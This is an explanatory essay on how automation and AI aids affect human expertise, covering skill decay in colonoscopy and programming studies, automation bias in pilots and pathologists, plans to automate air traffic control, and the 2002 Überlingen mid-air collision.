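Students who had relied on the automatic version saw their scores fall by 40 percentage points, twice the drop among those who had kept using the slide rule. They also found the last session harder work than the first. But everyone got worse, probably because they had only just learned the method and nobody told them which answers were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how quickly a new skill fades than about veterans. No group took eight weeks off, so the experiment shows that using the automatic version is poor practice for doing the work by hand, but not that it is worse than doing nothing.

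### Doctors after three months with AI

Evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

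The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after, when they worked without the AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Lack of practice does not explain this drop well, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also argued that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over so short a period. They said this to rule out other causes that come with time, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a rapid loss of skill. They suggested that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors could probably correct their lapse in attention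 much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists and examined almost twice as many patients as before. In twenty earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. With the AI's help, however, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. This also suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although the doctors may instead have become worse even with help.

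Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply done unusually well in the three months before they began using the AI.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline over three years at one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. They compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI.

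*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, disputed this reassuring conclusion because, in the same data, doctors without AI had found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggested that AI might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Alternatively, the patients in the two kinds of room may have been less alike than they seemed, since an experienced doctor should rarely overlook an invasive cancer. In that case, the comparison would be weak evidence about the doctors' skill in either direction.

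The two studies' results conflict on whether veterans get worse. Neither study shows what happens to newcomers, because the Polish doctors had been in medicine for almost 28 years on average, and Okumura and colleagues left out examinations by novices.

### Learning with AI from the start

Researchers have recently begun to test people who use AI while they are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

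The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports a gap of 17 points. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. This is worrying if people are expected to supervise machines, since a supervisor's main job is to notice and understand errors.

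Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

The programmers were new to Trio, but all had coded before, more than half of them for at least seven years. The experiment therefore can't show whether a complete beginner would become a good programmer with AI. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less with tools that do more of the work without asking.

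In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report similar results from much larger experiments. In one, 585 people worked on fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of them, and the others solved 77 per cent. An earlier version found a larger gap, with scores of 57 and 74 per cent, but the researchers had probably exaggerated it by accident. They had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

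The loss was again greatest among people who had asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. But all of these people could already do simple fractions, so they were hardly learning a new skill, and fifteen minutes is too short to forget an old one. Many of them had simply practised less than the others, and some may have lost patience when the help stopped.

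*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they had to work alone. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper. That could matter at work, where AI help may cost an employee nothing and save time.

It takes years to become an expert, and Shen and Tamkin's sessions lasted about an hour. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while the plentiful records of how people use AI at work mostly show them using skills they already have. The experiments support the claim that people tend to learn less from a task when a machine does the difficult part, but the paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale. If people learn less in this way every day for years, newcomers may well never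 become experts, but nobody has yet followed a group of them long enough to find out.

### Machines as teachers

Professional Go players have got better since machines overtook them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon had access to programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo, the players made significantly better moves and played more moves that nobody had tried before. They may have memorised some of these from the programs, but they still had to remember and choose them without help during a game.

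A Go player who studies with a program can choose a move first and then see what the program would have played. This gives the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to build intuition. An operator who sees the machine's answer before thinking about the problem learns much less from it. Go players also have a strong reason to learn, because they can't use the program in tournaments.

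*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar contrast among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Between 2018 and 2025, users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users linked to the teams for two elite contests that don't allow AI. Perhaps these users added AI to their practice, while others used it instead of practising. But people who reach elite contests are unusually talented and motivated, and the researchers had to infer who was using AI.

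If a test without AI encourages people to keep learning, airlines and hospitals could use one too. They could also have trainees commit to a decision before seeing the machine's. That would be slower, so it suits training and quiet periods better than emergencies.

### Skills that people can do without

Some lost skills are not worth saving (few pilots will ever need a slide rule), but a skill that seems useless may support another one that matters. Before the flight-planning experiment, the researchers interviewed six pilots, who were happy to leave exact calculations to a computer but thought that a good pilot should be able to estimate the answer. Estimating lets a pilot who types in the wrong distance see that the fuel figure looks wrong. The pilots thought that people learn to estimate by first doing the calculations themselves.

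A machine may also help so much that it is worth losing some unaided skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Doctors found significantly more adenomas with AI, whether or not they were already highly skilled.

Suppose the most pessimistic reading of the Polish study is right, and doctors who get used to AI find adenomas in six percentage points fewer patients when it is off. Suppose also that AI adds eight points to this lower level. Doctors would then do two points better than before with the AI on and six points worse with it off. If the AI is on in a share *p* of examinations, patients benefit overall when

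2*p* > 6(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 75 per cent. A hospital that used AI for nearly every patient would come out ahead, but one that used it every other day would do harm.

This works for colonoscopy because the hospital can usually postpone an examination if the computer breaks down. Bainbridge similarly distinguished plants that can shut down cheaply, which she thought should do so automatically, from systems that must keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. Where a failure leaves people only a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If designers couldn't provide one and the damage would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Human skill is therefore most valuable in systems that can't stop but leave people some time to think.

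### Practising for surprises

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or by using a simulator if that was too risky. But telling people to practise without help may not be enough. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did.

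The kind of practice matters too. Casner, Geven and Kent Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave eighteen airline pilots three emergencies that they had to practise regularly. When the emergencies came as they did in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Regular training had taught them what to do but gave them little practice in recognising when to do it, because a pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure doesn't have to recognise one.

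This result partly supports the critics, because the pilots knew the rules and still had trouble using them. But the fault lay in how they had practised. An airline could keep the same procedures and stop telling pilots in training which emergency comes next.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested that idea in the Netherlands. According to Inside Science, they told one group of pilots which control problems to expect in a simulated aircraft and left the other group to work these out as they happened. The second group also had more varied exercises. Both groups then faced a surprise. According to PsyPost (2018), the pilots with unpredictable training made better use of the throttle and managed their airspeed better. The two groups did about equally well in tests without a surprise, so the unpredictable training seems to have helped specifically with the unexpected. *Using Unpredictability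 and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a closely related account from Delft University of Technology, reports that there were 21 airline pilots and that the training involved only half an hour of flight time.

That is a useful gain from very little training, but nobody knows how long it lasts. The pilots took the test soon after training, while a real emergency might come months or years later. If the ability to work out what is wrong fades as quickly as the other thinking skills that Mengelkoch and colleagues tested, airlines would have to repeat the training often. The test also surprised the pilots with a problem that they could solve using what they had just practised. Bainbridge thought that instructors could prepare people for unknown faults only by teaching general ways of investigating.

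The pilots in Landman's study already knew how to fly, and half an hour of surprise exercises helped them use that knowledge. A newcomer who has only watched a machine do the work has much less knowledge to use, and would need a long course of such exercises to replace the experience that earlier generations gained on the job.

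## Deferring to the system's answer

An operator can keep a skill through regular practice and still fail to use it once a machine has given an answer. In simulator studies that Mosier describes, pilots shut down an engine because of an apparent fire and later said several indicators had confirmed it, although those indicators had never appeared. The pilots presumably knew how to check for a fire, and they believed they had done so.

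This is an example of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Automation bias differs from skill decay because the person can still do the job well when the machine is off. It also differs from justified trust. Following the machine's answer is sensible if it is more likely to be right than any the person could work out in the time available, even when it turns out to be wrong.

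A person who obeys a binding order isn't showing automation bias, because the order leaves no choice. But advice can be hard to distinguish from an order. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level four the computer suggests one option, and at level six it carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. An operator who is still thinking when the time runs out has accepted the computer's answer by default.

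Advice can displace a person's judgement by arriving before they have looked at the situation and by influencing which evidence they then look for. Organisations can add to the pressure to defer by asking people to explain their decisions only when they depart from the advice.

### An aid that helped and misled

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people with a computer aid make errors they would not make without one. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red or when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that indicated which button to press and when. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

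The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka gives the average scores in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The unaided score for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other scores from the total.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
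| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 40 per cent of the events that it failed to report. These can't have been hard to see, because students without the aid noticed nearly all of them. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

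The students with the aid did better overall, although Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people without it outperformed those who had it. That claim is true of the events that the aid got wrong, but the scoring favoured the unaided students. Any button press counted as noticing an unreported event, even if it was the wrong button, and when the aid reported a fault that didn't exist, students without it only had to do nothing. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, where the students had little at stake if they were wrong.

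### How a suggestion changes the search

A suggestion can mislead experts even when they look for alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which storms threatened their planned route. Ten pilots drew new routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each problem appeared.

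The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer's first suggestion passed between two severe thunderstorms, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas are changeable, and these two might have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who saw the suggestion automatically. The groups were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

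Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggested route explored another direction in detail, compared with five of those who drew their own routes. Several worked out a route to the west but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on the last part of it. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

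In an easier problem, drawing their own routes made pilots think harder about the weather. They had to choose one leg at a time, so they zoomed in and saw that one possible leg ran close to a forecast storm. Six of these ten pilots chose a wider detour. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 took its route, often after looking only at a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but the pilots who drew their own had thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

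Drawing a route without suggestions also had drawbacks. In another problem, four of the ten pilots without suggestions turned south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel, and three pilots in this group had never looked at the winds. During the San Antonio flight, two pilots made six attempts before settling on a route, which a crew in an emergency may not have time to do. One pilot chose a detour that used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable alternative.

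Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for what they saw. Alberdi (2009) also objects to the term, because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. If pilots overlook a danger because the display shows a whole country at once, a better display may help more than a warning to be careful.

### Experts with ten seconds to decide

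Recent evidence on time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they had ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

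| Condition | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 percentage points | 11.7 percentage points |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |

The AI reduced the experts' average error, including under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7 per cent, experts who had been right on their own moved with the AI to the wrong side. They moved from wrong to right in only 29. An aid can therefore reduce average error while making threshold decisions slightly worse.

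These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the ten-second limit (19 each), but they were larger with the limit, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had less time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related pathology study, found that experts normally relied more on AI advice that was close to their own estimate. Under time pressure, this preference weakened and their overall reliance on the AI increased.

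The figure of 7 per cent may be too high, because nobody in the 2026 experiment judged the images a second time without AI, and some experts might have crossed the 25 per cent line anyway through ordinary inconsistency. A countdown is also an artificial pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that some other studies found that people rely on automation more under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less.

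Experience partly protects people from deferring to a system's wrong answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
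|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. These figures come from different sets of mammograms, though, and don't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern for ear infections. Wrong advice misled medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years of experience least.

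These results support the claim that people can have a skill and not use it. They also make the loss of expertise more worrying, because the least experienced people are the least able to resist bad advice.

### Who has to explain the mistake?

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described a typical expert system of the time. The user entered the data it required and could only accept or reject its solution, but remained responsible for the outcome. Woods called this a double bind. If a mistaken override would have serious consequences for them, users may never override the machine. Or they may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject everything it recommends. Woods later studied technicians working with a diagnostic system in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987).

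A simple calculation shows how unequal blame could produce this behaviour. Suppose there are two options, and an operator thinks that the machine has chosen the wrong one with probability *q*. Let *B* be the blame for a mistaken override and *b* the blame for following bad advice. Overriding leads to less expected blame only when

*qb* > (1 − *q*)*B*,

which means when *q* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *b*). If both mistakes are equally harmful, the safest policy is to override whenever *q* is above 50 per cent. But if a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, operators who want to protect themselves will wait until they are 80 per cent sure.

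Experiments on accountability haven't tested this imbalance directly, and their results differ. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable they made pilots for their performance in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their assigned condition, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

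*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more encouraging result with 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. An organisation might therefore reduce automation bias by holding people responsible for the quality of their decisions, whether or not they followed the machine. Questioning only those who depart from the advice may well encourage deference.

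### Asking people to decide first

One way to stop advice from displacing a person's judgement is to ask for the judgement first. In the critiquing systems that Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues worked on in the 1990s, the person solves the problem, and the computer comments only when it detects a possible mistake. Layton and colleagues suggested a similar approach for flight planning, in which an alert would warn pilots if their route passed too close to a developing storm. A critiquing system can still be wrong, and people may take a lack of comment as approval in a situation that its designers never considered. But they will at least have looked at the evidence before they see the computer's comments.

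*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how people's accuracy changed when they interpreted medical images and then saw an AI system's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Judging first did not fully protect people from bad advice. These figures can't show whether it helped at all, because they don't include a comparison with people who saw the AI's opinion from the start.

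Delay is hardest to arrange when time is short, which is also when it is most needed. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for emergency medical services, people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to observe the situation first. Having enough time afterwards helps them evaluate the advice and makes them less likely to follow it blindly. A paramedic may not have time for either. Mosier reports that pilots under time pressure also searched less thoroughly for information and diagnosed problems less accurately, so a hurried first judgement may be unreliable.

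Designers can also display how confident the system is in its answer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies of this. In one, clinicians generally made better diagnoses when they could see the AI's level of certainty, but did worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations helped experts deal with uncertain advice but did not help non-experts. Stated confidence is useful only if it falls when the system is likely to be wrong. The AI models that Kelly and colleagues tested often gave wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

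Some simpler remedies have had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Neither did adding a second crew member, although that person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must check the aid did not significantly reduce these errors. None of the measures helped students notice events that the aid had failed to report.

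### When deference makes sense

Relying on a machine that is usually right is often reasonable. The pathology experts in Rosbach's study gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. If two estimates are equally accurate and have independent errors, their average has half the variance of either one, so moving towards the AI's estimate is not in itself a mistake.

Skitka's students also benefited from their aid overall. When its instructions were right, the aided students did about 12.7 percentage points better than the others, and when it failed, they did about 51.6 points worse. If those differences stayed the same, the aid would help as long as its failure rate *w* satisfied

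0.127 × (1 − *w*) > 0.516 × *w*,

which means as long as it failed in fewer than about 20 per cent of events. The real aid failed in 12 per cent. But if a mistake did ten times as much harm when the aid had failed, the limit would drop to about 2.4 per cent, and this aid would do more harm than good.

People who can tell which cases the machine handles poorly can do better than those who always defer or never defer. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 cases are unfamiliar. The machine is right in 99 per cent of familiar cases and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while the expert is right in 90 and 60 per cent respectively. The machine gets about 976 cases right and the expert 894, so an expert who can't tell the cases apart should always defer.

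Now suppose a warning sign, such as a reading that doesn't fit, appears in 16 of the unfamiliar cases and 10 of the familiar ones.

| Cases with the warning sign | Number | Machine right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 16 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Total | 26 | 14.7 | 18.6 |

The expert should override the machine in these 26 cases, which gives about four more correct decisions. To find them, though, the expert has to look for the sign in all 1,000 cases, and will see nothing unusual in 974. A busy expert could reasonably decide that the search isn't worth the effort. But if each of the four extra mistakes could destroy an aircraft, the organisation has good reason to give people time to look.

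Deference is most dangerous when an organisation relies on people to catch the machine's mistakes. If it expects operators to catch nine out of ten wrong answers, it expects 100 of every 1,000 to get through. But if operators followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, about 650 would. The organisation could easily overlook this if the machine was nearly always right, because the combined record of machine and operator would still look excellent. To find out how well operators catch mistakes, it would have to examine the cases in which the machine was wrong, or put wrong answers into simulator exercises.

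## Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work under strict rules, but the rules leave many of their decisions open. An en-route controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector, usually high up and far from any airport, and talks to the aircraft in it by radio. In most American en-route airspace, the rules require aircraft to stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Rules also set the wording of instructions, and pilots have to repeat each one so that the controller can catch a misheard number.

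The rules leave the controller to decide how to keep the aircraft apart. For example, two airliners may be converging at 35,000 feet while a third, just above them, needs to descend through the same airspace to land. The controller could turn one aircraft, slow another, or keep the third high for a few more minutes. Each choice affects other traffic and the controller of the next sector. The controller also has to decide which problem to solve first, and whether to act now or wait until it is clearer how close the aircraft will come. A sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs that could conflict, and one with 30 contains 435, so nobody can consider every pair in turn.

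Seamster, Redding and colleagues (1993) studied air traffic control in *Cognitive Task Analysis of Expertise in Air Traffic Control*. A cognitive task analysis describes the judgements and knowledge a job involves, as well as the actions an observer can see. In their account, the core of the job is maintaining a mental picture of the sector and a plan for its traffic, which the controller revises as aircraft come and go.

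A separation minimum limits how close aircraft may get but leaves the controller to decide how to keep them apart, unlike the instruction to eject, which specifies the pilot's action. Controllers make these decisions all day and usually see within minutes whether they worked. For ordinary traffic, this is close to the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein thought intuition deserves trust. People can therefore become experts while following strict rules. But controllers would lose much of this practice if a machine made the decisions, as the US government once planned.

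### The plan to automate en-route control

In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. That year the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, launched a project called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA. In the early stages, the computer would predict conflicts between aircraft and then suggest solutions to the controller. In the final stage, AERA 3, it would choose the solution and send the instruction to the aircraft itself. People would supervise the system and handle whatever it couldn't.

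Domogala's *Back To The Future* quotes the memoirs of Gary Nelson, an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, which worked on AERA for the FAA. The FAA expected to save a great deal of money by needing far fewer controllers. It planned to merge about 180 facilities that handle traffic near airports into about 23 large centres, but it would have had to keep some of the old facilities staffed in case a centre failed. Controllers' pay also depended on how much traffic their facility handled, so those who remained after the mergers would be paid more. Nelson recalled that when analysts asked whether the modernisation would save real budget money, the answer was "No".

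AERA 3 also relied on equipment in the aircraft. Its planners hoped that an onboard collision-avoidance system could keep aircraft safe at the last minute, and they underestimated how vulnerable satellite navigation is. Domogala points out that pilots in several regions now face jammed or false satellite signals.

Congress cancelled the project in 1994, after it had cost far more than planned. AERA 3 never controlled live traffic, so its cancellation is not evidence that a computer would have done worse than a person. Domogala was also writing for an international federation of controllers' associations, whose members had good reason to welcome the project's failure. But the need for backup staff is a difficulty for any similar plan. If the backup controllers have no traffic to handle, they will get out of practice, and if they handle traffic regularly, the organisation can't save the cost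 of their salaries.

Some of the early work survived as a decision aid called the User Request Evaluation Tool. It warns controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and lets them test a route change before ordering it.

### Where to stop

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of the US National Research Council favoured extensive automation for collecting and displaying information, and for decisions that involve little risk or uncertainty. Where risk and uncertainty are high, it advised that the computer should do no more than suggest an action. This advice would have ruled out AERA 3, but not the stage before it.

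The panel was worried about what would happen when the automation failed. Controllers can recover only if they have enough time to understand the traffic and respond. Automation may leave them less time by allowing aircraft to fly closer together, and controllers who haven't been directing the traffic need longer to understand it.

Suppose a controller who takes over from failed automation needs five seconds to register each aircraft, or 75 seconds for 15 aircraft and 150 seconds for 30. Two airliners flying straight towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If the automation fails when they are 40 miles apart, they will be within five miles of each other in about 131 seconds. A controller with 15 aircraft has time to turn them, but one with 30 may not have finished registering the traffic by then.

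The panel also advised against designs in which recovery depends on skills that are likely to degrade. This rules out having controllers watch a machine for years and then take over by hand, which Bainbridge worried about in industrial plants. An organisation could follow the advice by giving controllers regular practice, or by designing the system so that a failure leaves aircraft on routes that keep them apart for a while. The advice is hard to enforce, though, because the panel gave no figure for how much risk or uncertainty is too much.

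### Stepping in only for exceptions

In the 1990s, the aviation industry proposed a system called "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart. Controllers would step in only in exceptional situations. Managing by exception is older than computers. In 1911, Frederick Taylor, an engineer who wrote about factory management, recommended that managers read only summaries, with an assistant pointing out unusually good or bad results.

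In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied what free flight would be like for controllers. It didn't exist yet, so they invented incidents that could happen under it, such as a communications failure, thunderstorms or a loss of cabin pressure. They taught the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, then asked them to resolve the incidents together.

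They found that controllers were in a double bind. If controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence that the pilots needed help, and they slowed the traffic and added to their own work. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse.

A computer can't easily tell the controller when to act. It can work out from radar that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, which Dekker and Woods call an anomaly. They call it an "exception" only if the people responsible are not handling it well, or won't be able to. Radar does not show whether the pilots have noticed the other aircraft and are about to turn.

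The timing is awkward. Suppose, for example, that the computer predicts 100 conflicts, pilots will resolve 98 of them, and a controller needs one minute to understand any conflict before acting.

| Time before the conflict | Conflicts still unresolved | Share that need the controller | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 2% | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 40 | 5% | 4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 8 | 25% | 1 minute |
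| 1 minute | 4 | 50% | None |

An alarm set at ten minutes would be unnecessary 98 times out of 100, and controllers would probably learn to ignore it. An alarm set at one minute would be right half the time but would come too late to use. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers typically set such thresholds too early or too late.

According to a 1976 report on steel plants that had introduced automatic control, supervisors could see little of what the system was doing and didn't know how their own actions would interfere with its corrections, so they often let problems grow. Good supervisors look for trouble instead of waiting for reports. But an air traffic controller who watches every aircraft closely enough to do this is still doing much of the old job, so automation saves less time than planners hoped.

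The researchers built these incidents to expose weaknesses in free flight, so the study can't show how often controllers would face the double bind. The participants were also new to the system and with experience might have found better ways to work. But they were practising controllers with intact skills, so the double bind doesn't depend on skill decay. Controllers who had spent years only watching would probably find it worse.

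### A conflict that the aid missed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight, with and without an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

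The controllers evidently knew how to find such a conflict, so missing it looks like automation bias rather than a loss of skill. The students Skitka studied similarly overlooked events that their aid failed to report, but the controllers were professionals doing a version of their own job. The result also makes the National Research Council's limit look less protective. The limit allows an aid that only points out conflicts, yet people may still stop looking for the ones it misses.

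An aid can also lose people's attention by warning them too often. The NBAA (2026), a trade association for business aviation, raised this problem in testimony to the US Senate about TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. TCAS often gives an alert when aircraft are 600 feet apart, although the rules in some airspace let them pass within 500 feet. Pilots who get alerts during legal flights may become complacent about them, yet pilots have only seconds to follow a TCAS command to climb or descend.

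### The collision over Überlingen

TCAS works independently of controllers. The unit in each aircraft repeatedly signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate how soon the aircraft will meet. If a collision seems likely, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

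Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss company controlled this airspace from Zurich. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, several things had already gone wrong there:

- One controller was working at two desks because his colleague had gone to rest. Managers had tolerated this practice on quiet nights for years.
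- Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controller's screen no longer gave its visual warning of conflicts. He didn't know this.
- The main telephone link to neighbouring centres was off for the same work, and the backup line was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried several times to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.
- A delayed flight into Friedrichshafen was taking up the controller's attention at the other desk, and he couldn't reach that airport by telephone either.

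He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster |
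| 13 | The 757's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS command |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. A more senior pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know he was contradicting TCAS, because its instructions did not appear on his screen. He depended on the pilots to report them, and he did not register the 757 crew's report. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

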